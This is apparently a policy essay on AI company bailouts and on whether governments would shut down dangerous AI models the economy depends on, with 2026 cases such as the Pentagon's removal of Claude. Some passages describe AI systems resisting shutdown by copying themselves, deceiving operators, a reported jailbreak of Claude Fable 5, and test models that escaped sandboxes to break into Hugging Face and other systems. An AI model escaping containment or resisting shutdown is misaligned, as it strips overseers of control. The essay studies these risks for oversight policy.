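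The form of government help matters less than who bears the risk. If the government guarantees a data center's debt and the AI company renting it goes bankrupt, taxpayers pay the lenders just as they would in a bailout. Government contracts can also keep a weak company going for years, so it may never need to ask for a rescue.

But calling every subsidy a bailout hides how differently subsidies affect lenders. A tax credit pays a company for building something. If the company fails, its lenders still lose their money, so they have a reason to be careful. A loan guarantee removes that reason. By this test, the tax credits OpenAI wanted are ordinary industrial policy, which may or may not be wasteful. The loan guarantees for manufacturers would be more like the government's implicit backing of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, except that they would be explicit and the government could charge for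 them.

### Why a rescue might be unnecessary

Officials usually rescue banks in a hurry because depositors are withdrawing their money. An AI provider has no depositors, so its failure could be much slower. It might run out of cash over months as investors declined to put in more, which would give officials time to work out who would lose from its failure and to look for a buyer.

Ordinary bankruptcy also suits an AI provider better than it suits a bank. The automatic stay freezes a company's old debts while it continues to trade. At a bank this would freeze customers' deposits, but an AI provider's debts don't include anything its customers own. The provider's model is a file, and it works as well the day after a bankruptcy filing as the day before, as long as somebody pays for the computers that run it.

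A provider that loses money overall may still be able to afford that. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, spends $30 billion on running its models for customers, and spends another $35 billion on research and on training new ones. It loses

$50 billion − $30 billion − $35 billion = −$15 billion.

If a bankruptcy court stopped the research and training, the company would earn $20 billion a year before paying its old debts. Customers would eventually leave as rivals' models improved, but the earnings might last long enough for the company to be sold. The calculation would be wrong if the company was selling access to its models for less than it cost to run them, or if customers left as soon as they heard about the bankruptcy.

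Leicht adds that much of the investment in AI would survive a crash. Some of the spending consists of promises to buy chips and rent data centers that nobody has built yet, and companies could cancel or renegotiate these promises. Existing data centers could serve other customers. Leicht argues that the collapse of a carmaker destroys more because car factories are very expensive to convert to other uses.

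This point is convincing for buildings and power connections, but less so for chips, which soon fall behind newer ones. A data center that finds a new tenant at a much lower rent also still does useful work while its lenders lose money. The point therefore weakens the case for rescuing the service, which would mostly survive anyway, more than the case for rescuing the lenders.

Leicht's other objections are political. Governments rescue companies that employ many voters or have obvious strategic value, rather than those with the highest market valuations. OpenAI has relatively few employees, and most of them live in California, which is not a swing state. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument, because people would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn what its makers predicted. The industry is also unpopular, and politicians who rescued it would have to defend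 the decision at the next election.

Leicht's point about strategic value is weaker now than it was originally. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, so by late 2026 a company could plausibly fail because it had promised its suppliers too much, even though its models were in great demand. Unpopularity also might not prevent a rescue, since Congress passed TARP in 2008 even though voters intensely disliked the bank rescues.

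### Rescues outside banking

Governments have rescued companies for centuries. Leicht's oldest example is the British East India Company, which Britain supported in the 1770s because the empire depended on it for trade and administration. The modern American cases are more informative.

| Rescue | Public help | What happened to the owners | Result for the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed, 1971 | Guarantee for up to $250 million of bank loans | Kept their shares | No loss |
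| General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–09 | About $80 billion, including help for their finance arms | Lost nearly everything | Loss of about $9 billion |
| Airlines, 2001 | $5 billion in grants, up to $10 billion in loan guarantees | Mostly kept their shares at first | Most airlines got no guarantee |
| Airlines, 2020 | More than $50 billion for wages | Kept their shares | Mostly grants, so little repayment |

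Lockheed is the best precedent for a rescue on strategic grounds. It was a major supplier to the US military, but it was in trouble partly because of a civilian airliner, the TriStar. The Senate approved its loan guarantee by a single vote. Rolls-Royce, the British company that made the TriStar's engines, had gone bankrupt earlier that year. The British government bought the engine business instead of rescuing the whole company, and left the old company's shareholders and creditors with the proceeds of the sale. A government that needs a company's work may therefore not have to save its investors.

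The government can rescue a company even after Congress refuses to. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to help General Motors and Chrysler. Eight days later President Bush lent them money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress had created for financial companies. The Obama administration then put both carmakers through bankruptcy in about six weeks each and financed the process. Shareholders lost almost everything and General Motors' bondholders received shares in the new company, but the factories stayed open.

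This is the most useful of the four cases for AI because it combined bankruptcy with public money. In the spring of 2009, no private lender would finance such large bankruptcies. An AI provider that failed during a credit crisis might also struggle to borrow money to pay for computers while a court looked for a buyer. Casar's resolution opposes federal help that would sustain an insolvent AI company's operations. On a strict reading, this could rule out a temporary loan to keep a model running during bankruptcy, even though such a loan could be made without rescuing shareholders.

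Airlines have survived both with and without government help. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, but the board in charge approved only about $1.6 billion. It rejected United Airlines in December 2002. United filed for bankruptcy within days but kept flying, and it emerged from bankruptcy more than three years later. In 2020 the pandemic hit every airline at once, through no fault of their own, and Congress paid most of their wage bills. The government could refuse to help one weak airline when others could carry its passengers, but it could not refuse the entire industry. Acharya and Yorulmazer found the same pattern in banking.

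None of these companies closely resembles OpenAI or Anthropic. The carmakers and their suppliers employed hundreds of thousands of people in politically important states, and the pandemic gave Congress an excuse for rescues that it would not have for an AI company with bad investments. Lockheed is the closest match, and its rescue passed by one vote.

### Profiting from an expected rescue

A company can gain from looking too big to fail even if it is never rescued. Leicht thinks this benefit was the main attraction for OpenAI, which would struggle to regain the trust of customers and investors after an actual bailout.

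An AI company that seems too big to fail gains political and financial benefits even if it never fails. AI developers want faster permits for data centers, more electricity and favorable copyright rules, and officials are less likely to withdraw such support if they fear that doing so would crash the stock market. Investors, suppliers and foreign governments are also more willing to commit money to a risky project if they think Washington will rescue it. These benefits don't appear in a government's accounts.

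On this view, Friar's remark was a blunder. The expectation was valuable because nobody had to defend it. Once Friar named it, the White House felt obliged to deny it, and critics began to treat OpenAI's other requests as disguised bailouts, including some that Leicht considers sensible.

But a denial can't do much to weaken investors' expectation of a bailout for long when that expectation rests on what officials will want to do in a crisis. A year after Sacks ruled out a bailout, Schiff still suspected that investors were counting on one. Neither Leicht nor Schiff shows that this expectation led lenders to offer AI companies better terms, which prices could reveal.

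### What market prices show

If lenders expected the government to rescue an AI company, they would charge it unusually low interest rates, as they did large banks. The best evidence of that expectation would be the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default.

In mid-October 2026, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 288 basis points a year, or $2.88 for each $100 of bonds, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). The same article gives prices of 424 basis points for SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI, and above 1,000 for CoreWeave, which owes nearly $50 billion. 董, in *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场*, puts the closing price of insuring CoreWeave's debt at 1,117.

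These prices imply a chance of default. Suppose lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if Oracle defaulted. A price of 2.88 percent a year then implies a yearly chance of default of

2.88% ÷ 60% = 4.8%,

which adds up to about 22 percent over five years.

| Company | Cost of insurance, basis points a year | Implied chance of default within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 288 | 22% |
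| SoftBank | 424 | 31% |
| CoreWeave | 1,117 | 64% |

董 reports a nearly identical 63 percent chance of default for CoreWeave and compares the price of its credit default swaps with the price of Lehman's a few days before the bankruptcy. The true chance is probably lower, because swap sellers also charge for taking on the risk.

An expected rescue would make the swaps cheaper, so the high price of CoreWeave's is evidence against one. If lenders thought that the government was 75 percent likely to rescue CoreWeave, they would expect a loss in only a quarter of the cases where it got into trouble. The company would then need a yearly chance of trouble of

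11.17% ÷ (25% × 60%) = 74%

to justify the price. That is very hard to believe, though a small chance of rescue would fit the price perfectly well.

The yields on bonds that finance data centers also suggest that lenders did not expect Washington to back every tenant. A special-purpose vehicle issues each bond and repays it from a single tenant's rent. At the end of September 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 董 quotes, bonds backed by CoreWeave's rent paid about 400 basis points more than safe government debt. The figure was about 195 where Google had promised to stand behind the tenant, and about 150 where Amazon was the tenant. On $10 billion of debt, the difference between 400 and 195 is $205 million a year. Lenders clearly value a guarantee, but the one they accepted lower yields for came from Google. If they had thought that Washington stood behind all the tenants, they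 would have had less reason to care who the tenant was.

The prices also give some support to Leicht's claim that data centers keep their value. The CoreWeave bond with the lowest extra interest, 218 basis points, was for a site due to be finished within weeks. Lenders seem to worry less about the tenant once a building is nearly ready, presumably because somebody else could rent it.

The largest technology companies can borrow almost as cheaply as governments, though the cost of insuring the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia reached record highs in October. These companies are so profitable that they would be safe borrowers without a government guarantee, so their low borrowing costs are not evidence of one.

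None of these prices is for the debt of OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that officials would be most tempted to save. The government might let CoreWeave fail because other companies could take over its data centers, but still rescue the developer of a model that the military relied on. Lenders' doubts about a CoreWeave rescue are therefore only weak evidence about whether the government would rescue a developer.

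If AI developers' bonds and shares traded widely, economists could test more directly whether investors expect a government rescue, using the contingent claims method they have applied to banks. They could also check whether the cost of insuring the bonds against default jumped on days when officials ruled out a bailout, or fell after an intervention like the one at Nvidia. Rating agencies might also say that they had raised a company's rating because they expected government support, as Fitch did for banks.

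## Whether governments would switch off a dangerous AI system that the economy relies on

A government could let an AI company go bankrupt and still be unwilling to switch off a dangerous model. If investigators warned that a widely used model might cause a disaster, the government might have the legal power to stop it and engineers might be able to shut it down in an afternoon, but hospitals, banks and the tax office would all be using it. Several writers have argued since 2000 that people in this position might keep the power to stop an AI system and never use it. Their argument is most convincing when the danger is uncertain and slow to appear. But governments have accepted enormous losses when harm was already visible, and they can often restrict a model without withdrawing it.

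### The dependence argument

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, made an early version of the argument. He predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made them better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in 1998 in a forthcoming book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted to seeing "some merit" in the reasoning.

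In Kaczynski's passage, nobody hands over power deliberately and no machine seizes it. The better-known worry is different: that an AI system might stop people from switching it off, for example by copying itself across the internet. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) discuss both problems in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, and warn that once AI helps to run power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down might disrupt civilization.

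In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) applied the idea to AI companies. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic remarks, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. Neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to become harder as models gained more users and were used for more sensitive work, and thought that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would object. If they are right about regulators, the people responsible for ordering a shutdown may also resist it.

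In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the end of this process "irreversible entanglement". They compare AI to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without immense damage, and add that people would lose the skills they needed to take back control. They also think a government could not remove AI from its armed forces without falling behind its rivals.

Competition helps explain why nobody would act earlier to stop the economy from becoming reliant on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. People and companies will also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so the human fallback may disappear before anyone needs it. Elected politicians might keep their formal powers but rely on AI for advice on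 using them. Governments might also come to rely on taxes from AI profits, in which case a shutdown would cut their income.

The most careful version of this argument is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which examines the separate steps that would have to go wrong before AI caused a catastrophe. They argue that an organization may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They think this is avoidable, because independent fallbacks, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions would all make the system easier to stop.

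All of these works are predictions about how people will behave, and none documents a government that left a dangerous model running because the economy needed it. But Sienicki and Sienicki at least turn a vague fear of dependence into a question about costs, which a simple calculation can make clearer.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Let S be the cost of shutting a model down, H the harm that it might do if it keeps running, and p the probability of that harm. Leaving the model on has an expected cost of p × H. An authority that counts only these things should stop the model when p × H is greater than S, which means when

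p > S ÷ H.

The numbers here are purely illustrative. If a shutdown would cost $200 billion and the feared harm is $10 trillion, the threshold is

$200 billion ÷ $10,000 billion = 2%.

Now suppose that users have a fallback that removes 80 percent of the cost of the shutdown. The remaining cost is $40 billion, and the threshold falls to

$40 billion ÷ $10,000 billion = 0.4%.

If the authority's experts put the chance of disaster at 1 percent, the authority should stop the model when the fallback exists and leave it running when it doesn't, even though the danger is the same. Besides softening the effects of a shutdown, a fallback therefore changes which warnings are worth acting on.

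The calculation assumes that a shutdown prevents all the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one component may not stop the wider process it belongs to. Other copies may still be running, and people may already have acted on the model's answers. If a shutdown would prevent only half the expected harm, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 percent.

### Why officials might still wait

The economic cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate, while experts are likely to disagree about the chance that the system will cause a disaster. Suppose the company's scientists put that chance at 0.5 percent and the government's testers put it at 5 percent. If the threshold for a shutdown is 2 percent, an official who would rather wait can justify waiting by accepting the company's estimate.

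The official also knows that shutting the system down may look like needlessly wrecking a useful service, even if it is the right decision. Patients at a hospital that loses its software will know within hours whom to blame, but nobody will see a disaster that the shutdown prevented, and the company can keep saying it would never have happened.

Delay also adds to dependence. Suppose the cost of a shutdown grows by half every year as more organizations build the model into their work, while the evidence of danger gradually gets stronger:

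| Year | Cost of shutdown | Threshold | Estimated chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 billion | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | $300 billion | 3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | $450 billion | 4.5% | 4% |
| 4 | $675 billion | 6.75% | 6% |

An official who applies the formula afresh each year will always decide to wait, even though the estimated danger has quadrupled. By the fourth year, the expected harm is $600 billion, three times what a shutdown would have cost at the start. The official's mistake is to ignore how each year's decision affects the next.

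Waiting can still be sensible. If a two-month test could settle whether the danger is real, it might be worth two months of extra dependence on the system. But the official should weigh that added dependence and have some idea of what the test might show.

Finally, whoever makes the decision bears only part of the cost and part of the harm. Here is the same model from three points of view, again with invented numbers:

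| Who decides | Its share of the shutdown cost | Its share of the harm | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The world as a whole | $200 billion | $10 trillion | 2% |
| The provider's home country | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion | 10% |
| The provider | $100 billion | $500 billion | 20% |

The home country has most of the jobs and many of the customers, but only a fraction of the people a global disaster would hurt. The provider's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, which gives them the same reason to take big risks as the shareholders of a weak bank. Other countries would suffer most of the harm but may have no power over the company.

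International rivalry could further raise the threshold for a shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind another country. They are discussing a race to automate AI research, but a government considering withdrawing its best model would face similar pressure if a rival was likely to keep using its own.

### Why forbearance is the closer parallel

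A government has to act publicly to bail out a bank, such as by voting for money or signing a guarantee, but it can leave a dangerous AI model running without any such step. The regulator can order another test, accept the company's promise of a fix, or describe the evidence as inconclusive. This is much more like forbearance, in which bank supervisors don't closely question how a troubled bank values its loans.

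Forbearance also gives an AI provider that expects an investigation a reason to spread its model as widely as possible before the regulator decides, because every hospital or ministry that comes to depend on the model makes a shutdown more expensive. Ordinary sales work has the same effect, even if the provider isn't trying to make a shutdown harder.

Regulators may also be more lenient if the problem is widespread, as Kasa and Spiegel found with weak banks. If investigators discovered the same fault in every leading model, a regulator might hesitate to withdraw any of them, because users would have no alternative.

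The parallel with banking fails in a way that matters for policy. An insolvent bank usually runs out of cash eventually, or its depositors rush to withdraw their money, so the authorities have to act. A dangerous model may be reliable and profitable until it causes a disaster, so nothing forces the regulator to decide before then whether to shut it down.

Shutting down an AI system is easier to reverse than closing a bank. A closed bank loses its staff and customers within weeks, and its loans may go to a dozen buyers. An AI provider still has the model after a shutdown and can switch it back on if the danger turns out not to be real. Some customers will have moved to a rival by then, so the provider may not fully recover, but society can undo most of the mistake. The usual argument for forbearance, that waiting is better than doing something irreversible, is therefore weaker for AI than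 for banks. It may even support a temporary shutdown while investigators find out more.

### Evidence from earlier closures

Governments sometimes stop activities that the economy relies on. In the spring of 2020 they closed schools, shops and borders within weeks because of the pandemic. World output fell by about 3 percent that year, or very roughly $2.5 trillion, though some of this would have happened anyway because people were afraid to go out. The total fall was more than ten times the shutdown cost in the example, so a large S doesn't always prevent governments from acting.

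By the time governments imposed lockdowns in the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals were filling up and officials could count the dead every day. Governments also kept power stations, food shops and hospitals open. The pandemic therefore shows that governments will accept a very large economic loss to prevent a visible harm. It is weaker evidence that they would switch off an essential service to prevent a harm that hadn't happened yet.

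The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison because regulators had to judge whether a machine was safe. They grounded it worldwide in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The United States acted three days after the second crash, later than China and the European Union. After the first crash, the US regulator had estimated that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed, but had let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

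Regulators were therefore willing to ground a profitable company's most important product, but only after the second disaster. Airlines also had thousands of other aircraft to fall back on. If the first disaster caused by an AI system were bad enough, a government that waited for a second might be too late.

### If the harm is extinction

Some people will object that the cost of a shutdown is irrelevant if the feared harm is human extinction, because no amount of disruption could be as bad. Suppose we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figure that US agencies use when they decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Then H is $80,000 trillion. With a shutdown cost of $200 billion, the threshold is

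$0.2 trillion ÷ $80,000 trillion = 2.5 in a million.

This happens to be close to a limit from the Manhattan Project. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some of the project's scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, Compton answered three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerated risk from AI to stay near that figure.

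The arithmetic supports a very low risk threshold for shutdown, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model to within a few parts in a million. AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one Compton's colleagues used to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and their estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of thousands. A regulator who used this threshold would probably have to shut down every advanced model or rely on estimates little better than guesses.

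Druzin and colleagues reply that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible grave and irreversible harm without waiting for scientific proof. They quote a well-known criticism that the principle can forbid every option at once, since regulation and inaction are both dangerous. This would be a real difficulty if shutting down an AI system cut off electricity or medical care. But a society can usually recover from even a terrible blackout and can't recover from extinction, so precaution favors the shutdown if the two dangers are equally likely.

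But this is mostly an argument about what governments should do. An official who accepts it will still face angry voters the next morning, and may find it easy to believe that the true probability is zero.

### Partial restrictions

The best reason to doubt the dependence argument is that governments and companies can restrict a model without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues list many ways to do this. A provider can ban particular users or limit how many requests each may send. It can also filter out dangerous answers, stop the model from browsing the web or acting on its own, or forbid its use in high-stakes work. In one hypothetical case they describe, opposition forces use a model to run a destabilization campaign against a small country's government. The provider limits how many requests most customers can send but exempts approved customers in fields such as emergency services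 and energy.

Partial measures can be worthwhile when a full shutdown isn't. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so a shutdown that costs $200 billion isn't worth it. But a restriction that costs $20 billion and halves the danger prevents $50 billion of expected harm, so the authority should impose it at once. It can tighten the restriction later if the evidence gets worse. Officials may also find a restriction easier to order than a shutdown because they don't have to admit that the whole model was a mistake.

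How well this works depends on what is wrong with the model. If the problem is criminal users, a provider can exclude them and keep serving everyone else, but even then it may fail. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, attackers find a way around a model's safeguards. The company considers limiting the model to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

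If investigators suspect that the model itself deceives its operators, exempting essential services could be the worst choice. The model would stop handling people's emails and school essays but keep running in power companies and hospitals, where a deceptive system could do the most damage. Yet officials would be most reluctant to cut off those users. A light restriction can also become a form of forbearance, because it lets a regulator say it has acted. None of these measures works for open-weight models once other people have copies.

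A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have required developers of very powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. As Druzin and colleagues note, it would also have required them to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That provision was reasonable, since a careless shutdown could kill people, but without a requirement to prepare a fallback, it might have given developers a lawful reason to delay.

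### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Union now has a legal power of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a company for documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the company's model, with help from independent experts if it wants (Article 92), and ask the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

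Article 93 allows the Commission to make these requests where they are "necessary and appropriate", but sets no level of danger at which the Commission must act. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may lead the company to promise improvements. This is sensible if the fault is easy to fix, but it also allows the kind of delay that Congress tried to prevent in banking when it gave regulators deadlines in 1991.

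The penalties may also be too small to force a withdrawal. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. If it earned $10 billion a year in Europe, it would lose more by withdrawing its model than by paying a single fine, although few large companies would want to defy the Commission openly.

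The Commission's power also covers only the European market. A restriction would mostly hurt European users, while the same model would keep running elsewhere. That wouldn't matter much if the danger was bad medical advice to European patients, but if the model might help somebody start a pandemic, Europe would suffer the disruption of a shutdown and still be exposed to most of the risk.

The first test may come from incidents in the summer of 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models escaped from environments meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests. In October, the European Commission's AI Office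 asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

The law may not apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its scope. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations might begin that month, though Faisal reports that the decision could slip into January.

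About five months after the July incidents, the Commission had asked questions but had not opened a formal case. The reports mention possible fines but no plan to withdraw a model. The Commission moved slowly compared with bank regulators, who try to complete a resolution over a weekend. But it would be unfair to call this forbearance yet. The models escaped during tests, the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and the Commission may reasonably think that better test environments would solve the problem without taking anything away from the public.

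The inquiries show that the Commission is willing to challenge the two most prominent AI developers. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would withdraw a model that European businesses use every day, because investigating a company does those businesses almost no harm. A better test would be a case in which the Commission found a serious fault, accepted the company's promise to fix it by a deadline, and then had to decide what to do when the company missed it.

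## What happened when users had to give up an AI system

In 2026 the US military removed Anthropic's Claude, the only AI model it had relied on in its classified systems. The removal took about seven months, roughly a month longer than ordered, and rival models took over the work. This is the best evidence so far of how hard it is for an organization to give up an AI system it depends on, although nobody had found anything wrong with Claude. In June the government also made Anthropic withdraw two newer models on security grounds, and Anthropic complied within hours.

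### The contract dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't safe for either use and repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

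An unnamed official was already saying in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that any break would need "an orderly replacement". On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. The two threats seem contradictory, but the second shows how much the military valued Claude.

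Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, except for the Pentagon and some others, which got six months. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

Many civilian agencies acted much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department, which was also disabling Claude, told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to check for these before deciding to switch Claude off. The speed of these removals suggests few of the agencies were using Claude for anything urgent.

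### Seven months of removal

The United States was fighting Iran when the phase-out began, and the military kept using Claude in the war, according to CBS News reporting cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

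Installing a different model in place of Claude was "simple", according to a source quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Replacing what people had built around Claude was harder. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the military for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained many prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Replacement systems also needed security certification, which one contractor, Joe Saunders, thought could take 12 to 18 months.

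Staff had to adjust too. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn where to look for them. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some users delayed. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Lenders behave in much the same way when they doubt a promise not to bail out a bank. Other staff obeyed the order and went back to doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel.

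In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10, nine days after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael said Maven had switched "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still running in Maven after the deadline. Even if Michael was right about Maven, the removal as a whole was late by his own account.

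On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

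### How hard a test was it?

The removal counts against the strongest versions of the dependence argument. A determined government took away a system that many of its own staff preferred, in the middle of a war, and did so in about half the time Saunders had expected. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting, and by October the Pentagon was also using models from Google and xAI and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

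The military's dependence on Claude even became an argument for removing it. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic's conditions seemed more worrying as the military relied more on Claude. But officials were moving the work to other AI models, so removing Claude did not make the military less dependent on AI.

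It is also unclear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, people who worked with the military had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. The models may have improved by September, but Michael and Sankar both had reasons to call the change a success, and neither gave measurements.

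The conditions for replacing Claude were also unusually favorable. The Pentagon is a single customer that can order its staff to comply. Amodei said he wanted a "smooth transition" and didn't want troops to lose important tools in combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The military used Claude more like a chatbot added to existing software than like an agent acting on its own, according to Kahn. An organization that had handed whole jobs to agents would probably find them harder to replace.

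Above all, officials did not think they were removing a dangerous model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so it could afford to wait while its staff found replacements. Suppose instead that a model had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. A seven-month phase-out would carry a risk of about

2% × 7/12 = 1.2%,

so more than half of the first year's danger would remain. If officials had thought Claude was that dangerous, they would have had to choose between accepting this risk and cutting off soldiers in the middle of a war. The Pentagon case doesn't show which they would have chosen.

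Shutdown also posed a practical difficulty in the California case, because Anthropic could not access, change or switch off the copies of Claude on military systems. An order to Anthropic would not have stopped them. The Pentagon or its contractors would have had to switch them off.

### Two models withdrawn on security grounds

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern.

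Formally, the restriction barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A regulator that wants to restrict a model to certain users therefore has to know whether the provider can identify those users.

By Sunday, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that they argued the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", who were using them to find and fix security flaws. If they were right, withdrawing the models itself created a security risk, which a government should count among the harms of a shutdown.

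The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The fix was a single filter that blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had found, according to Tom's Hardware, and a government testing center reviewed the safeguards first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticizes the government for having no set process for approving such models. Without one, it is hard to tell whether officials lifted the controls because the danger had passed or because customers were angry.

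This is better evidence than the Pentagon case that a government will act on a suspected danger, because officials were willing to take a leading company's best models off the market before any disaster had happened. But Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that withdrawals would be easiest at this stage, and the same order a year later would have been a much harder test of the government's willingness to act.

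### The return of GPT-4o

A provider can also struggle to withdraw a model even when it has a newer one ready. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had lost a tool they were used to and others because they had become emotionally attached to it. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it soon did.

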